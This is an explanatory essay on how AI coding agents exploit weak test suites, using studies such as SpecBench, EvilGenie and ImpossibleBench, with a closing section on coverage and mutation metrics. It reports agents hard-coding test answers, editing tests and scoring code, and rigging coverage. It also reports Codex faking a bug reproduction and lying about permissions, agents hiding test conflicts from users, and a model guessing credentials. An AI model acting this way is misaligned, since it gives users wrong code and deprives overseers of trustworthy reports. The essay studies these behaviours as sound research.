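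In an extreme example from *SpecBench*, an automatic search discarded a partly working C compiler in favour of a table of stored answers because the table passed more of the visible tests. Milder cases are common. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment* (2026), Justin McCarthy describes a team at StrongDM whose rules forbid people to write or review code. The team's agents soon began taking shortcuts. McCarthy writes that "return true is a great way to pass narrowly written tests". A function that always returns "true" passes any test where "true" is the right answer.

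Fitting a program to a few visible cases isn't necessarily dishonest. Luu looked at programs that other people had built with agents to play the board game Azul. One had made a move that even a beginner would have avoided. Its developer got Claude to make a series of fixes, which stopped that move but not other bad moves with the same underlying cause. Luu also found it easy to produce versions of a game-playing program that beat all their predecessors, with an apparent gain of 1,000 or 2,000 rating points, but were no better against opponents with a different style. This happened because the versions were selected for how well they beat earlier ones.

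### Deliberate cheating

Sometimes agents interfere with the check itself. In a report quoted by NIST, the US standards agency, the AI evaluation organisation METR describes models trying to raise their scores by changing the tests or scoring code, or by getting hold of an existing answer. These attempts often succeeded. Regehr has seen agents leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig coverage measurements and hard-code specific test cases into a program. Agents that also write the tests can write ones that always pass, which Willison notes are no help.

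Agents may be more likely to cheat when they are stuck. In *Genie Wants to Leap*, Kent Beck considers what happens when AI tools restructure a large program. Small changes pile up until the tool can't make progress, and it may then delete tests or fake parts of the program to "succeed". This fits the harder task above, where most of the ways to pass were wrong.

It is often hard to tell cheating from a mistake by reading the finished code. If the shop's delivery function contained a special rule for baskets of €50 with a €5 voucher, the agent might have added it just to pass the test or because it misunderstood the voucher policy. The Qwen Team distinguishes wrong code that passes because the tests are weak from cases where the agent exploits leaked information, such as the original fix found on the internet. To detect those cases, the team examines the agent's commands and edits as well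 as the final code.

Even a detailed record may not reveal what the agent understood. In 2025, Luu asked Codex to find the change that had introduced a bug. After several wrong answers, Codex named a plausible change and said a test had confirmed it. Luu asked for a video from the normal test environment. Codex falsely replied that it didn't have permission, and instead supplied a video from another browser setup that showed the feature working before the change and failing after it. When Luu tried to reproduce the bug by hand, he found that Codex had built an artificial environment to fake the result. It is hard to see this as an accident, but the model might not have understood that it was deceiving Luu. It might have been producing the evidence he asked for without keeping track of whether it was real.

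The user gets wrong code whether or not the agent knows it is cheating. The difference matters when choosing a response, because telling the agent not to cheat can only help if it knows.

### What 3,000 passing tests can prove

Passing tests can limit how often a program is likely to fail, provided the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose the shop draws N real orders at random and checks the program's price for each. If the program gets a share *p* of all real orders wrong, the chance that it passes all N tests is (1 − *p*)^N. This chance is 5% when *p* is about −ln(0.05)/N, or roughly 3/N, and it is smaller when *p* is larger. So if all N tests pass, the shop can say with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is below about 3/N.

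With 3,000 passes, the upper limit on the error rate is 0.1%, so a shop with a million orders a year could still get up to 1,000 of them wrong.

If Bun's 60,624 tests on Linux had been drawn at random from real use, the formula would put the failure rate below about 1 in 20,000. They weren't, so the formula doesn't apply. People usually write tests for cases they have thought of and bugs they have already fixed, so a common case that nobody thought of may have no test. Many tests also check nearly the same thing, so they are not independent.

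The guarantee doesn't hold if an agent has built the program around the tests. The 5% is the chance that a program with a failure rate of 0.1% passes 3,000 tests by luck. A lookup table that stores those 3,000 orders and their prices is certain to pass, but it gets almost every other order wrong. Its test results are identical to those of a perfect program, and adding more tests doesn't help if the agent can add their answers to the table.

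Hiding the tests solves only part of the problem if the agent can keep submitting new versions. Suppose it submits 100 versions that each get 0.1% of orders wrong, and it learns only whether each version passed every test. Each version has a 5% chance of passing. If their faults are unrelated, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^100, or 99.4%. The 3/N limit holds for a single program that was finished before anyone drew the tests.

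### What happened with automatic repair

Selecting code because it passes tests caused trouble long before coding agents existed. Around 2010, researchers began building tools that fixed bugs automatically, using a test suite to judge each attempt. One of the best known, GenProg, changed a program by deleting code or inserting code copied from elsewhere in the same program. It kept the more successful versions, combined them and repeated the process until one passed every test. GenProg had no language model and no way to represent what the tests were for, so it could not have cheated on purpose.

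GenProg's developers reported that it had repaired 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined GenProg's patches (its changes to the code) and found correct ones for only 2 of the 105 bugs. For 37 of the 55, none of the patches gave the right output even on the inputs in the test suite. Some of the tests checked only whether the program exited without reporting an error.

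Of the 110 GenProg patches that produced the right outputs for the suite, 104 amounted to a single deletion of functionality. If a feature causes a crash and no test requires the feature, removing it is an easy way to pass. Some patches also deleted important checks or opened new security holes. The researchers then built Kali, a tool that could only remove functionality. Kali found correct patches for 3 bugs and passing patches for 27, compared with 2 and 18 for GenProg.

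Qi and colleagues also reran GenProg with stronger tests that exposed its bad patches, and it produced no patches. One likely reason is that GenProg's simple edits could rarely express a correct fix. A later tool could make a wider range of edits, including correct fixes for 20 of the 105 bugs, but GenProg could have made only 3 of those fixes. Better tests can't help a tool that is unable to write the correct program, but they are more likely to help language models, which can write almost any program.

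Smith, Barr and colleagues, in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015), studied the same problem, which they called overfitting, a term from machine learning. They collected 998 buggy programs that students had written for six small assignments in a beginners' course. Each assignment had two independent test suites, one written by the instructor and one generated mostly by software. The researchers had GenProg and a similar tool repair each program using one suite, then tested the result with the other.

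The tools often broke behaviour that the first suite tested poorly. When a program already passed most of its tests, the tools were as likely to break a held-out test as to fix one. Suites with higher coverage led to better patches, as did tests a person had written from the requirements.

The students also overfitted, and the tools did no worse. The students' overfitting is more surprising because they never saw the instructor's tests. The grading system showed them only how many tests their program had passed, though they could submit as often as they liked. That score was evidently enough for some of them to end up with programs that passed the instructor's suite but failed the other one. The instructor's solutions were only 13 to 24 lines long, so the exact rates probably don't apply to large projects.

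### How training may strengthen the habit

Developers often train coding models with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a programming task many times, each attempt is tested automatically, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the attempts that passed. If a wrong program passes, training reinforces whatever produced it, such as writing a special case for the tested inputs or editing the tests. Over thousands of tasks, the model could learn to aim for passing the tests in general. The Qwen Team, which trains models this way, calls reward hacking "an inevitable consequence of sustained optimization towards an imperfect objective".

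Two studies summarised by Zhao and colleagues give some experimental support for this. In the first, by Thaman (2026), reinforcement learning raised the rate at which models exploited their tests from 0.6% to 13.9%. In the second, by Khalifa and colleagues (2026), just 1% cheating in the examples from an earlier stage of training led to severe cheating during reinforcement learning. Both studies used environments built to reveal cheating, so they are better evidence that training can teach models to cheat than of how strong the habit is in the agents people use.

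The Qwen Team's own data show no consistent link between suspicious behaviour and passing tests. An automated review looked for several such behaviours in training runs by one of the team's models, Qwen-Turbo. Overall, 60% of the runs passed their tests. The review judged that the model had overfitted to visible tests, deliberately or not, in 30% of runs, but only 52% of those runs passed. The pass rate was 41% among runs that tampered with the evaluation software and 72% among runs that retrieved an existing solution.

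These figures suggest that training would discourage overfitting and tampering and encourage looking up the answer, but they don't account for task difficulty. If the model used shortcuts mainly when it couldn't solve a task honestly, they might have raised its chances on those tasks even though its average success rate with them was low. Many training methods compare attempts at the same task, so they would then still reward the shortcuts. The team had also removed some easy ways to cheat, for example by deleting later changes from the projects' histories.

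Training can also reduce cheating. The Qwen Team began filtering out tasks with unclear instructions or unsuitable tests, and it monitored the model's behaviour for cheating. On three versions of a standard coding benchmark, the share of tasks solved by hacking fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the share solved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. These results don't show how much each measure contributed, but they suggest that no particular kind of cheating is inevitable. The team argues more broadly that a more capable model will find new weaknesses, so developers will have to keep improving the checks.

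It is fairly clear that rewarding models for passing tests can teach them to exploit those tests. Outsiders can rarely compare the same model before and after that part of its training, so it is much less clear how much of the behaviour of current commercial agents comes from it. A model that hasn't learned to exploit tests could still overfit to them, as GenProg did, if it kept changing a program until the tests passed.

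## How often agents exploit gaps in tests

An agent's score on a test suite doesn't show how much the agent exploited gaps in the tests, so researchers measure this in other ways. Some hold back a second set of tests and compare the agent's scores on the two sets. Others read the agent's code and commands, or set tasks that can be passed only by cheating. The measured rates of exploitation range from almost zero to 100%, mainly because the studies count different things and give agents different reasons to cheat.

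### Visible and held-out scores

The benchmark SpecBench, which Zhao and colleagues at Weco AI published in May 2026, compares how well a program does on visible and held-out tests. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser, which takes about 1,500 lines in the researchers' own version, to an operating system kernel of about 110,000 lines. For each task, the agent gets a written specification, some skeleton code and an average of 59 visible tests, each checking a single feature. After the agent finishes, the researchers run an average of 93 held-out tests, most of which combine several features.

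In the database task, for example, separate visible tests check whether the program can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups. A held-out test might do all three in one query. The specification requires these combinations, and the researchers' version of each program passes both suites. They then calculate:

gap = visible pass rate − held-out pass rate

A program that passes 98% of the visible tests and 60% of the held-out tests has a gap of 38 percentage points. The gap includes every kind of failure, deliberate or not.

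The researchers did about 2,000 runs with Codex (using GPT-5.2-Codex), Claude Code (using Opus 4.6) and OpenCode, an open-source agent that they paired with several other models. In each run, an outer program repeatedly prompted the agent to improve its code, using one of three strategies to choose which version to continue from. Scores on the visible tests were close to 100% in most settings, but scores on the held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code scored roughly 43 to 48 points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with all three strategies.

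Gaps were larger on larger tasks, where features can interact in more ways. Zhao and colleagues' summary gives the rise as 28 points per tenfold increase in code. Their main text gives 27 points and applies the figure to the 90th percentile, the level that only the worst tenth of runs exceed. Task size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21), but the largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks above 25,000. At 100 points, at least one program passed every visible test and no held-out test.

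Stronger models had smaller gaps, but even the best had one. The researchers ranked the models by their scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam that only crudely measures programming ability. All the models scored nearly the same on the visible tests, so a team that switched to a cheaper model could get much worse software without noticing any change in its test results.

Giving the agents more steps did not reliably narrow the gap, and in several settings the worst gaps widened. This was clearer in an earlier experiment by the same researchers, in which Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 tried to speed up small programs for graphics chips. The agents could see how fast each program ran by itself, while a private test measured whether it sped up the training of a whole AI model. The share of tasks with a visible gain exceeded the share with a real gain by 26.4 percentage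 points after 10 steps and by 57.8 points after 100.

In SpecBench's most extreme case, an automatic search chose a table of stored answers over a partly working C compiler. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC and saved their outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its "compiler" hashed each program's text, looked up the matching output and produced a program that printed it. This passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones. The discarded compiler had 7,900 lines and passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones.

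### Whether a gap means cheating

The stored table was plainly an exploit, but Zhao and colleagues call every positive gap reward hacking. They argue that a program that met the specification would pass both suites. This is a good reason to think a program with a gap is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the error came from an exploit.

An agent can easily produce a large gap without gaming the tests. Suppose it implements every feature well enough to pass the visible tests, but each feature has a 10% chance of failing when a test combines it with others. If a held-out test uses five features and their faults are independent, the program passes with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%. The gap is then about 41 points, close to Claude Code's.

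The C compiler written by Carlini's agents is a useful comparison because they built it without SpecBench, so they could not have fitted it to the visible tests. It still passed 97.8% of the visible tests but only 83.3% of the held-out ones, a gap of 14.5 points. Nearly all of the gap arose because the compiler failed to reject invalid programs, as 61 of the 299 held-out tests require. The gap might have been larger with entirely new tests, since 150 of the held-out tests came from the GCC suite, which the agents had used during development.

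Zhao and colleagues read some of the programs and found that the most common problem was what they call feature isolation. On the database task, agents often wrote separate pieces of code for joining, grouping and filtering. Each piece passed its own test, but the grouping code couldn't find columns that the joining code had created. One such program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out tests. The researchers write that the agents didn't do this deliberately, and that deliberate exploits were rare.

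They also tried adding tests of combined features to the visible suite. On the database task, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, which suggests that the agents could write correct code once they had feedback. On several other tasks the gap hardly changed, probably because the combinations were too difficult. On the C compiler task it grew by 25 points. This pattern is easier to explain by differences in difficulty and feedback than by a general wish to cheat.

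A small gap doesn't prove honesty either. Some of the C compilers in the benchmark had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

### Reading the agents' work

Reading the code can separate some of these cases. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026), first released in November 2025, gave agents 154 hard programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench collection. It held back 30% of each puzzle's test cases, up to 10, and let agents see and edit the rest, along with the script that ran them. AI judges and an automatic check for edited test files flagged suspicious runs, and a person reviewed them.

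The main comparison covered Codex with GPT-5, Claude Code with Sonnet 4 and Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 puzzles with clear requirements, the researchers classed five of the agents' 435 submissions (1.1%) as reward hacking. Claude Code hard-coded answers to test cases three times and Codex did so once. Gemini changed the test script once, although its program was correct. In a few other runs, Gemini deleted the test files after solving the puzzle, which looked like tidying up.

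Claude Code also submitted what Gabor and colleagues call heuristic solutions to 20.7% of the puzzles. Such a program might search properly for the answer when the input is small but always return zero when it is large, because zero is usually right. The researchers class these solutions as undesirable but not as reward hacking, since they may be the best the agent could manage. Claude Code's reward hacking rate is therefore about 2%, but it would be about 23% if heuristic solutions were counted.

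The other nine puzzles had tests that rejected some valid answers or contradicted the instructions. The agents hard-coded answers in 9 of 27 submissions (33%), about 30 times the rate on the clear puzzles, though the sample is tiny.

On EvilGenie's clear puzzles, nine programs passed all the visible tests but failed at least one held-out test. The researchers judged that four were honest attempts, three were heuristics and only two contained hard-coded answers. The held-out tests also missed some bad programs. Three of Claude Code's heuristics passed every test, and two of its three programs with hard-coded answers looked the same as ordinary failures because they also failed visible tests.

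The rates in *The Verification Horizon* (June 2026) are much higher. Qwen-Turbo overfitted to visible tests in 30% of its training runs, searched the project's history for clues in 21.1%, tampered with the software that ran the tests in 8.3% and tampered with the tests' oracles in 3.7%. It looked elsewhere for a fix in 7.0% of runs and retrieved an existing solution in 4.3%. These figures overlap because one run could show several of these behaviours.

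The overfitted runs that passed make up 15.5% of all runs and about a quarter of successful ones. The automated review also counted accidental overfitting, so these figures measure how often suspect code passed the tests, not how often the overfitting was intended to deceive.

The Qwen Team measured hacking on SWE-bench, a benchmark of bug reports from real software projects, before and after it began monitoring. Before monitoring, hacking accounted for about 42% of the model's successes, and for more than half on the best-known variant, SWE-bench Verified. Afterwards it accounted for less than 1%.

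The 42% is not an estimate of how many passing programs were wrong, because the monitor mostly checked for agents getting information they weren't supposed to have, such as the project's original fix. A copied fix spoils a benchmark score, but it is probably correct code, and a team that just wanted the bug fixed might still find it useful.

### Tasks that no honest program can pass

In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) changed the tests for LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench tasks to contradict the written instructions. In one version, a single expected answer is wrong, so a function that should return 2 for a certain input might have to return 3. In the other, two tests require different results from the same input. The researchers told agents to give the specification priority, not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test looked wrong. An agent could pass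 only by breaking these rules, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating and didn't have to judge each one separately.

In an October 2025 study, GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the SWE-bench tasks whose tests contained one wrong answer and 54% of those whose tests contradicted each other. On the contradictory tasks, the eight models in the study cheated an average of 38% of the time when they could submit several times and learn which tests had failed, and 33% when they couldn't.

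The models cheated in different ways. On the contradictory tasks, Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models sometimes returned an object programmed to count as equal to whatever the test compared it with. They also wrote functions that counted how often a test had called them and gave a different answer the second time. Zhong and colleagues cite a report from METR that o3 had altered a clock function to falsify its score. Such code is hard to explain as an honest misunderstanding of the task.

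On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated in 92% of cases when its instructions were loosely worded and 1% when they were strict. Letting agents stop and ask for human help also reduced cheating by some models. On the contradictory SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less.

Two studies from late 2026 used similar methods on newer models. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks, each with four correct tests and one that contradicted the specification. One task was to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but its contradictory test required the function to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama". Each of seven models made 120 attempts. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) ran three Claude models on ImpossibleBench's versions of the LiveCodeBench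 puzzles.

| Model | Study | Type of task | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | SWE-bench, one wrong answer | 76% |
| GPT-5 | Zhong and colleagues, October 2025 | Puzzles, one wrong answer | 2.9% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | Small functions, one wrong answer | 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | Small functions, one wrong answer | 86% |
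| Qwen3.7-Plus | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | Small functions, one wrong answer | 69% |
| Kimi K3 | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | Small functions, one wrong answer | 69% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | Small functions, one wrong answer | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | Small functions, one wrong answer | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ozer and Nti, October 2026 | Small functions, one wrong answer | 0% |
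| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ghosh, November 2026 | Puzzles, one wrong answer | 43% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ghosh, November 2026 | Puzzles, one wrong answer | 5.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Ghosh, November 2026 | Puzzles, one wrong answer | 3.3% |

None of the three Claude models passed any of Ghosh's puzzles with contradictory tests. Across both kinds of puzzle, their rates were 21.7% for Sonnet, 2.8% for Opus and 1.7% for Haiku.

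Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in Ozer and Nti's study but cheated on 43% of similar-looking tasks in Ghosh's, about a month later. A model's cheating rate on one set of impossible tasks is therefore a poor guide to its rate on another. One possible reason for the difference is that Ozer and Nti's agents finished by submitting a report, where they could explain the faulty test, while Ghosh's runs ended as soon as a submission passed. This is plausible because GPT-5 cheated less when it could ask for help. The puzzles were also harder than recognising a palindrome, so it may have been less obvious that the test was wrong.

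Pressure may also make agents cheat more. Across GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheating rate rose from 68% with no added pressure to 86% when the prompt described repeated failure and criticism. A threat of shutdown had no effect. Ozer and Nti made this comparison after seeing their main results, and their planned test, which combined the two kinds of pressure, was inconclusive. But the increase fits Beck's observation that AI tools take shortcuts when they get stuck.

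Agents can also learn to cheat from each other. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents puzzles with one faulty test and forbade them to write code to fit it. GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. When one extra sentence told it that code passing the visible tests was accepted, it cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%). In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that had seen only honest work. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

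This could be a problem for projects like Carlini's, where many agents read and extend the same code. However, Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and the results depended heavily on the puzzle. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one puzzle spread from 11% to 30% of agents in three rounds, but on another puzzle all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

### Whether the agents knew

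Changing code to satisfy a surprising test is often right. The agent in the online shop did this when a failing test revealed the voucher rule, which the customer's complaint hadn't mentioned. An agent that trusts tests over written descriptions will therefore get many ordinary tasks right but fail an impossible one.

In their main instructions, Ozer and Nti told agents to follow the specification but also said that the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. In a follow-up, they added a sentence giving the specification priority and telling agents to leave a contradictory test failing and explain why. None of the seven models cheated in any of the 280 runs. So at least in these simple tasks, much of the cheating seems to have come from uncertainty about what the user wanted most, or from agents resolving that uncertainty in the way that let them pass.

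Still, in 97% of the 467 runs in which an agent cheated, two AI judges agreed that the agent had recognised the conflict. The judges read the reasoning, code and final report from each run. In 34% of these runs, the agent described its own approach as a hack, hard-coding or cheating, and in 35% it considered whether a grader or reviewer would notice. These figures may be too low for GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini, which provide only summaries of their reasoning.

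The agents also differed in what they told the user. Kimi K3 clearly explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 runs in which it cheated, and often asked for a correction to the test. A user who read those explanations could easily fix the test. Gemini 3.6 Flash never clearly explained the conflict in 120 runs. One of its programs returned the wrong answer for the exact list in the faulty test and used a correct search for everything else. Gemini reported only that all the tests had passed, so a user would have no reason to look for a problem.

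In 159 of the 467 cheating runs, the agent recognised the conflict and then either kept quiet or misdescribed its code. These runs make up 19% of all 840, which is a better measure of deception than the overall cheating rate of 56%. The 19% figure still depends on AI judges' reading of the agents' reasoning, which may not fully record why they acted.

Asking a model about its intentions in advance may not help much. GPT-5.6 Sol rejected the shortcut in all 200 workplace dilemmas that Ozer and Nti gave it, but cheated in 86% of the coding runs.

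### How this applies to ordinary projects

The rates from impossible tasks would greatly exaggerate how often agents cheat in everyday work, because most tasks have an honest solution. They also measure something slightly different from exploiting a coverage gap, because the test in an impossible task checks the relevant behaviour but requires the wrong result. Agents' willingness to write a special case when the honest program fails does carry over.

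Suppose that 2% of a team's tasks have a wrong test, and that the team's agent writes code to fit the test in 80% of these. Suppose also that it hard-codes answers on 1% of the other tasks, which is close to the rate for clear puzzles in EvilGenie. The agent then cheats on 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 2.6% of all tasks, and more than half of the cheating comes from the few tasks with a wrong test. The 2% is invented, and the result would be different for a team with worse tests or a more careful agent.

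These studies don't show that agents exploit every gap. Agents rarely hard-coded answers to clear puzzles, and they could be persuaded to stop even when the tests were impossible. Gaps left by accident are a bigger problem on large tasks, where SpecBench's programs often failed on combinations of features that the visible tests didn't cover. For example, a team whose agent never cheats could still ship a database that joins tables and groups rows correctly but fails when a query does both.

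### Whether newer models do it less

The trend in cheating differs between companies and kinds of test. In ImpossibleBench, more capable models generally cheated more on the SWE-bench tasks, although Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. By May 2026, Gabor and colleagues had added newer models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They found no significant change in cheating over time across all the models, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. The puzzles had stayed the same while the models got better at solving them, so the researchers couldn't rule out that the models were now cheating on harder tasks instead.

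Anthropic's figures also suggest a decline, at least between some models. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45.0% for Opus 4.6. When the prompt discouraged cheating, the rates were 20.0% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported that the model cheated successfully in its training environments at or near the lowest rate of any recent model.

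The improvement has not been steady. The September card also reports that Claude Opus 5 was significantly more likely than Mythos 5.1 to use a leaked answer without telling the user, while earlier models were about as likely as Mythos 5.1. During training, some computer-use tasks accidentally rewarded Mythos 5.1 for guessing passwords and other credentials. The model began doing this in other computer-use tasks too, and Anthropic removed the faulty tasks from later training runs.

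Results from October and November 2026 further weaken the case that cheating will disappear as models improve. In one study, Gemini 3.6 Flash cheated at every opportunity, while two Claude models never did. In Ghosh's study, Sonnet 5.5 cheated far more often than both the smaller Haiku 5.5 and the larger Opus 5.5. Sonnet 5.5 also cheated much more often than GPT-5 had on similar puzzles a year earlier, though GPT-5 had no tools and the setups differed in other ways.

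## What coverage figures show and what they miss

SpecBench and EvilGenie used held-out tests to find what the visible tests missed. Most teams have no held-out tests for their own product, so they often judge their tests by coverage, which is easy to measure. A high figure is much harder to interpret than a low one, which is a reliable warning because tests can't catch a bug in code they never run.

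### Four measures and a delivery fee

Line coverage is the share of a program's lines that run during the tests. Branch coverage is the share of its possible decision outcomes that occur during the tests, so full branch coverage requires each "if" condition to be true at least once and false at least once.

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is stricter than branch coverage when a decision combines several conditions, because the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Suppose delivery is free if the order is large or the customer has a coupon. A large order and a small order, both without a coupon, are enough for branch coverage. MC/DC also requires a small order with a coupon, because otherwise no test shows that the coupon matters. The avionics standard DO-178B requires MC/DC for the most critical software on an aircraft.

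To compute a mutation score, a tool makes many copies of the program, puts one small deliberate bug into each, and runs the test suite on every copy. The score is the share of these copies, called mutants, that fail at least one test. Some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no test could catch them, and the score should ideally leave them out.

A small function shows how these measures can differ. Suppose a shop charges €10 for delivery, nothing on orders of €100 or more, and €5 less for members:

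```
fee = 10
if total >= 100:
    fee = 0
if member:
    fee = fee - 5
```

The shop has two tests. In the first, a non-member spends €120 and the fee should be 0. In the second, a member spends €50 and the fee should be 5. Both pass. Together they run every line and take both branches of each decision, so line and branch coverage are 100%. MC/DC is also 100%, because each decision has only one condition. But a member who spends €120 is charged −€5, since the function sets the fee to zero and then subtracts the discount.

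A stricter measure would count paths, the different routes through the code. This function has four, and the tests cover only two. However, the number of paths doubles with every further independent decision, as it did with the checkout options, so testing them all is rarely practical. The function also lacks a rule that the fee can't fall below zero, which no coverage measure can reveal because coverage only measures code that exists.

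Five mutants give a different picture of the same two tests:

| Change to the function | Fee in test 1 (should be 0) | Fee in test 2 (should be 5) | Caught? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at least 100" becomes "more than 100" | 0 | 5 | No |
| 100 becomes 110 | 0 | 5 | No |
| minus 5 becomes plus 5 | 0 | 15 | Yes |
| 0 becomes 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes |
| 10 becomes 11 | 0 | 6 | Yes |

The mutation score is 60%, and two mutants survive because no test uses an order close to €100. A third test, in which a non-member spends exactly €100, would catch both and raise the score to 100%, but the member who spends €120 would still be charged −€5.

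Mutation score has one clear advantage, because it depends on what the tests check as well as what they run. If somebody removed the expected fees from the tests, so they only confirmed that the function didn't crash, coverage would stay at 100% but the mutation score would fall to zero.

### Whether coverage predicts how many bugs tests catch

Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014), in *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, studied five Java programs of roughly 80,000 to 724,000 lines. They drew 31,000 smaller suites at random from the developers' own tests and measured how many mutants each suite caught. Suites with higher coverage generally caught more, but they also contained more tests. Among suites of the same size, the correlation between coverage and mutants caught was low to moderate.

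The size of the drop varied by project. For Joda Time, a date library, the correlation fell from at least 0.80 to about zero, so coverage was almost useless for ranking suites of equal size. For Apache POI, which reads and writes Microsoft documents, one version of the correlation fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, so coverage could still be useful there. Stricter kinds of coverage, including a close relative of MC/DC, were little better than line coverage at predicting a suite's effectiveness. Inozemtseva and Holmes concluded that coverage helps find undertested code but makes a poor target, and that the avionics rule may raise costs without improving quality.

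The study's method had two limits. It excluded mutants that the developers' full suite had missed, up to 35% of those in a project, on the assumption that no test could catch them. It also included few suites with very high coverage, the only level at which some earlier studies had found a benefit.

In the same year, Gopinath and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion from about 250 Java projects. Across projects, line coverage correlated strongly with the share of mutants caught, and adding suite size to their statistical model didn't improve its predictions. Chen and colleagues, including Gopinath and Holmes from the opposing studies, tried to resolve the contradiction in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria* (2020).

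Some researchers argue that comparing suites of equal size is misleading because developers don't aim for a particular number of tests. Developers write tests to exercise a feature or reproduce a bug, and the suite grows as a result. Coverage and size therefore rise together, so holding size fixed weakens the correlation between coverage and bug detection. This is a good objection to using the 2014 result as proof that coverage doesn't matter. But it doesn't establish coverage as a measure of quality, because correlation can't show whether raising coverage causes tests to catch more bugs.

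Chen and colleagues then compared ways of choosing tests for 231 real bugs. They went through developers' tests one at a time, keeping each test only if it covered something new. For the same number of tests, this caught more bugs than choosing at random and at least as many as keeping tests that caught new mutants. But they soon ran out of tests that covered new code, while some of the remaining tests still caught new mutants. Using coverage first and mutants afterwards worked best. Suites reduced to just enough tests for full coverage lost much of their ability to catch the bugs, whereas most suites reduced by mutation score kept it.

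Results for tests written by language models depend on whether the code being tested already has a bug. In *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, write 101,123 tests for 318 Java methods with known bugs. They counted a suite as detecting a bug if at least one of its tests failed on the buggy version and passed on the fixed one.

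When the models worked from the fixed code, those with higher average branch coverage also detected more bugs. The correlation was 0.86, but across only 13 data points, and two models count twice because they ran in two modes. Among suites by the same model, the correlation was typically below 0.2. Coverage could therefore help a team choose between models but was little use for judging one model's suites. The number of tests made little difference in either case.

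When the models worked from the buggy code, the correlation was weak in every comparison. In one example, a method for comparing text wrongly treated "abc" as different from the same letters in another type of object. A model given this code wrote a test that required the wrong answer. The test runs the faulty line, so it counts towards coverage, but it would fail if somebody fixed the bug.

The number of assertions in a test suite, or individual checks on a result, may be a better guide to its effectiveness than the lines it runs. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) reports that Zhang and Mesbah found a strong correlation between the number of assertions and a suite's effectiveness. But an agent could easily inflate that number too, and the count would include the assertion about "abc".

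### The case for a 90% rule

Some people who build software with agents now want more coverage than most teams ever had. Garry Tan, who runs the startup investor Y Combinator, argues that 90% coverage is the main way to keep agents on track. Forestwalk's *Test Coverage Won't Save You* quotes his rule: "Tests are the ratchet. 90% coverage, every PR [pull request], no exceptions." A ratchet turns in only one direction, and similarly, once a test checks how a feature behaves, a later agent can't easily break that behaviour without the test failing.

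The rule is more practical than it would have been a decade ago, because agents can write tests quickly enough to reach 90% coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes thought a benefit that appeared only at that level would be irrelevant to most developers, because so few could reach it.

Logic's *AI Is Forcing Us To Write Good Code* goes further and recommends 100% coverage. At any lower figure, an agent that finds an uncovered line can't tell whether the line predates its change. At 100%, every uncovered line comes from the current change, so the coverage report becomes a list of tests to write. The aim is to make the agent demonstrate how each line behaves instead of stopping when the code looks right. This is a sensible use of coverage even if the figure predicts bugs poorly. But the agent can satisfy the rule with tests that check almost nothing, and Regehr has seen agents rig the measurement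 itself.

Jenn Cooper, Forestwalk's chief technology officer, wrote the article as a reply to arguments like Tan's. She agrees that tests are necessary but points out that they only check whether code does what it did before, not whether the program is built well. Agents copy patterns from the existing code, so if a project has three slightly different ways of fetching data, the next agent may extend one, combine two or invent a fourth. Each change can look reasonable and pass its tests while the program as a whole becomes harder to work on.

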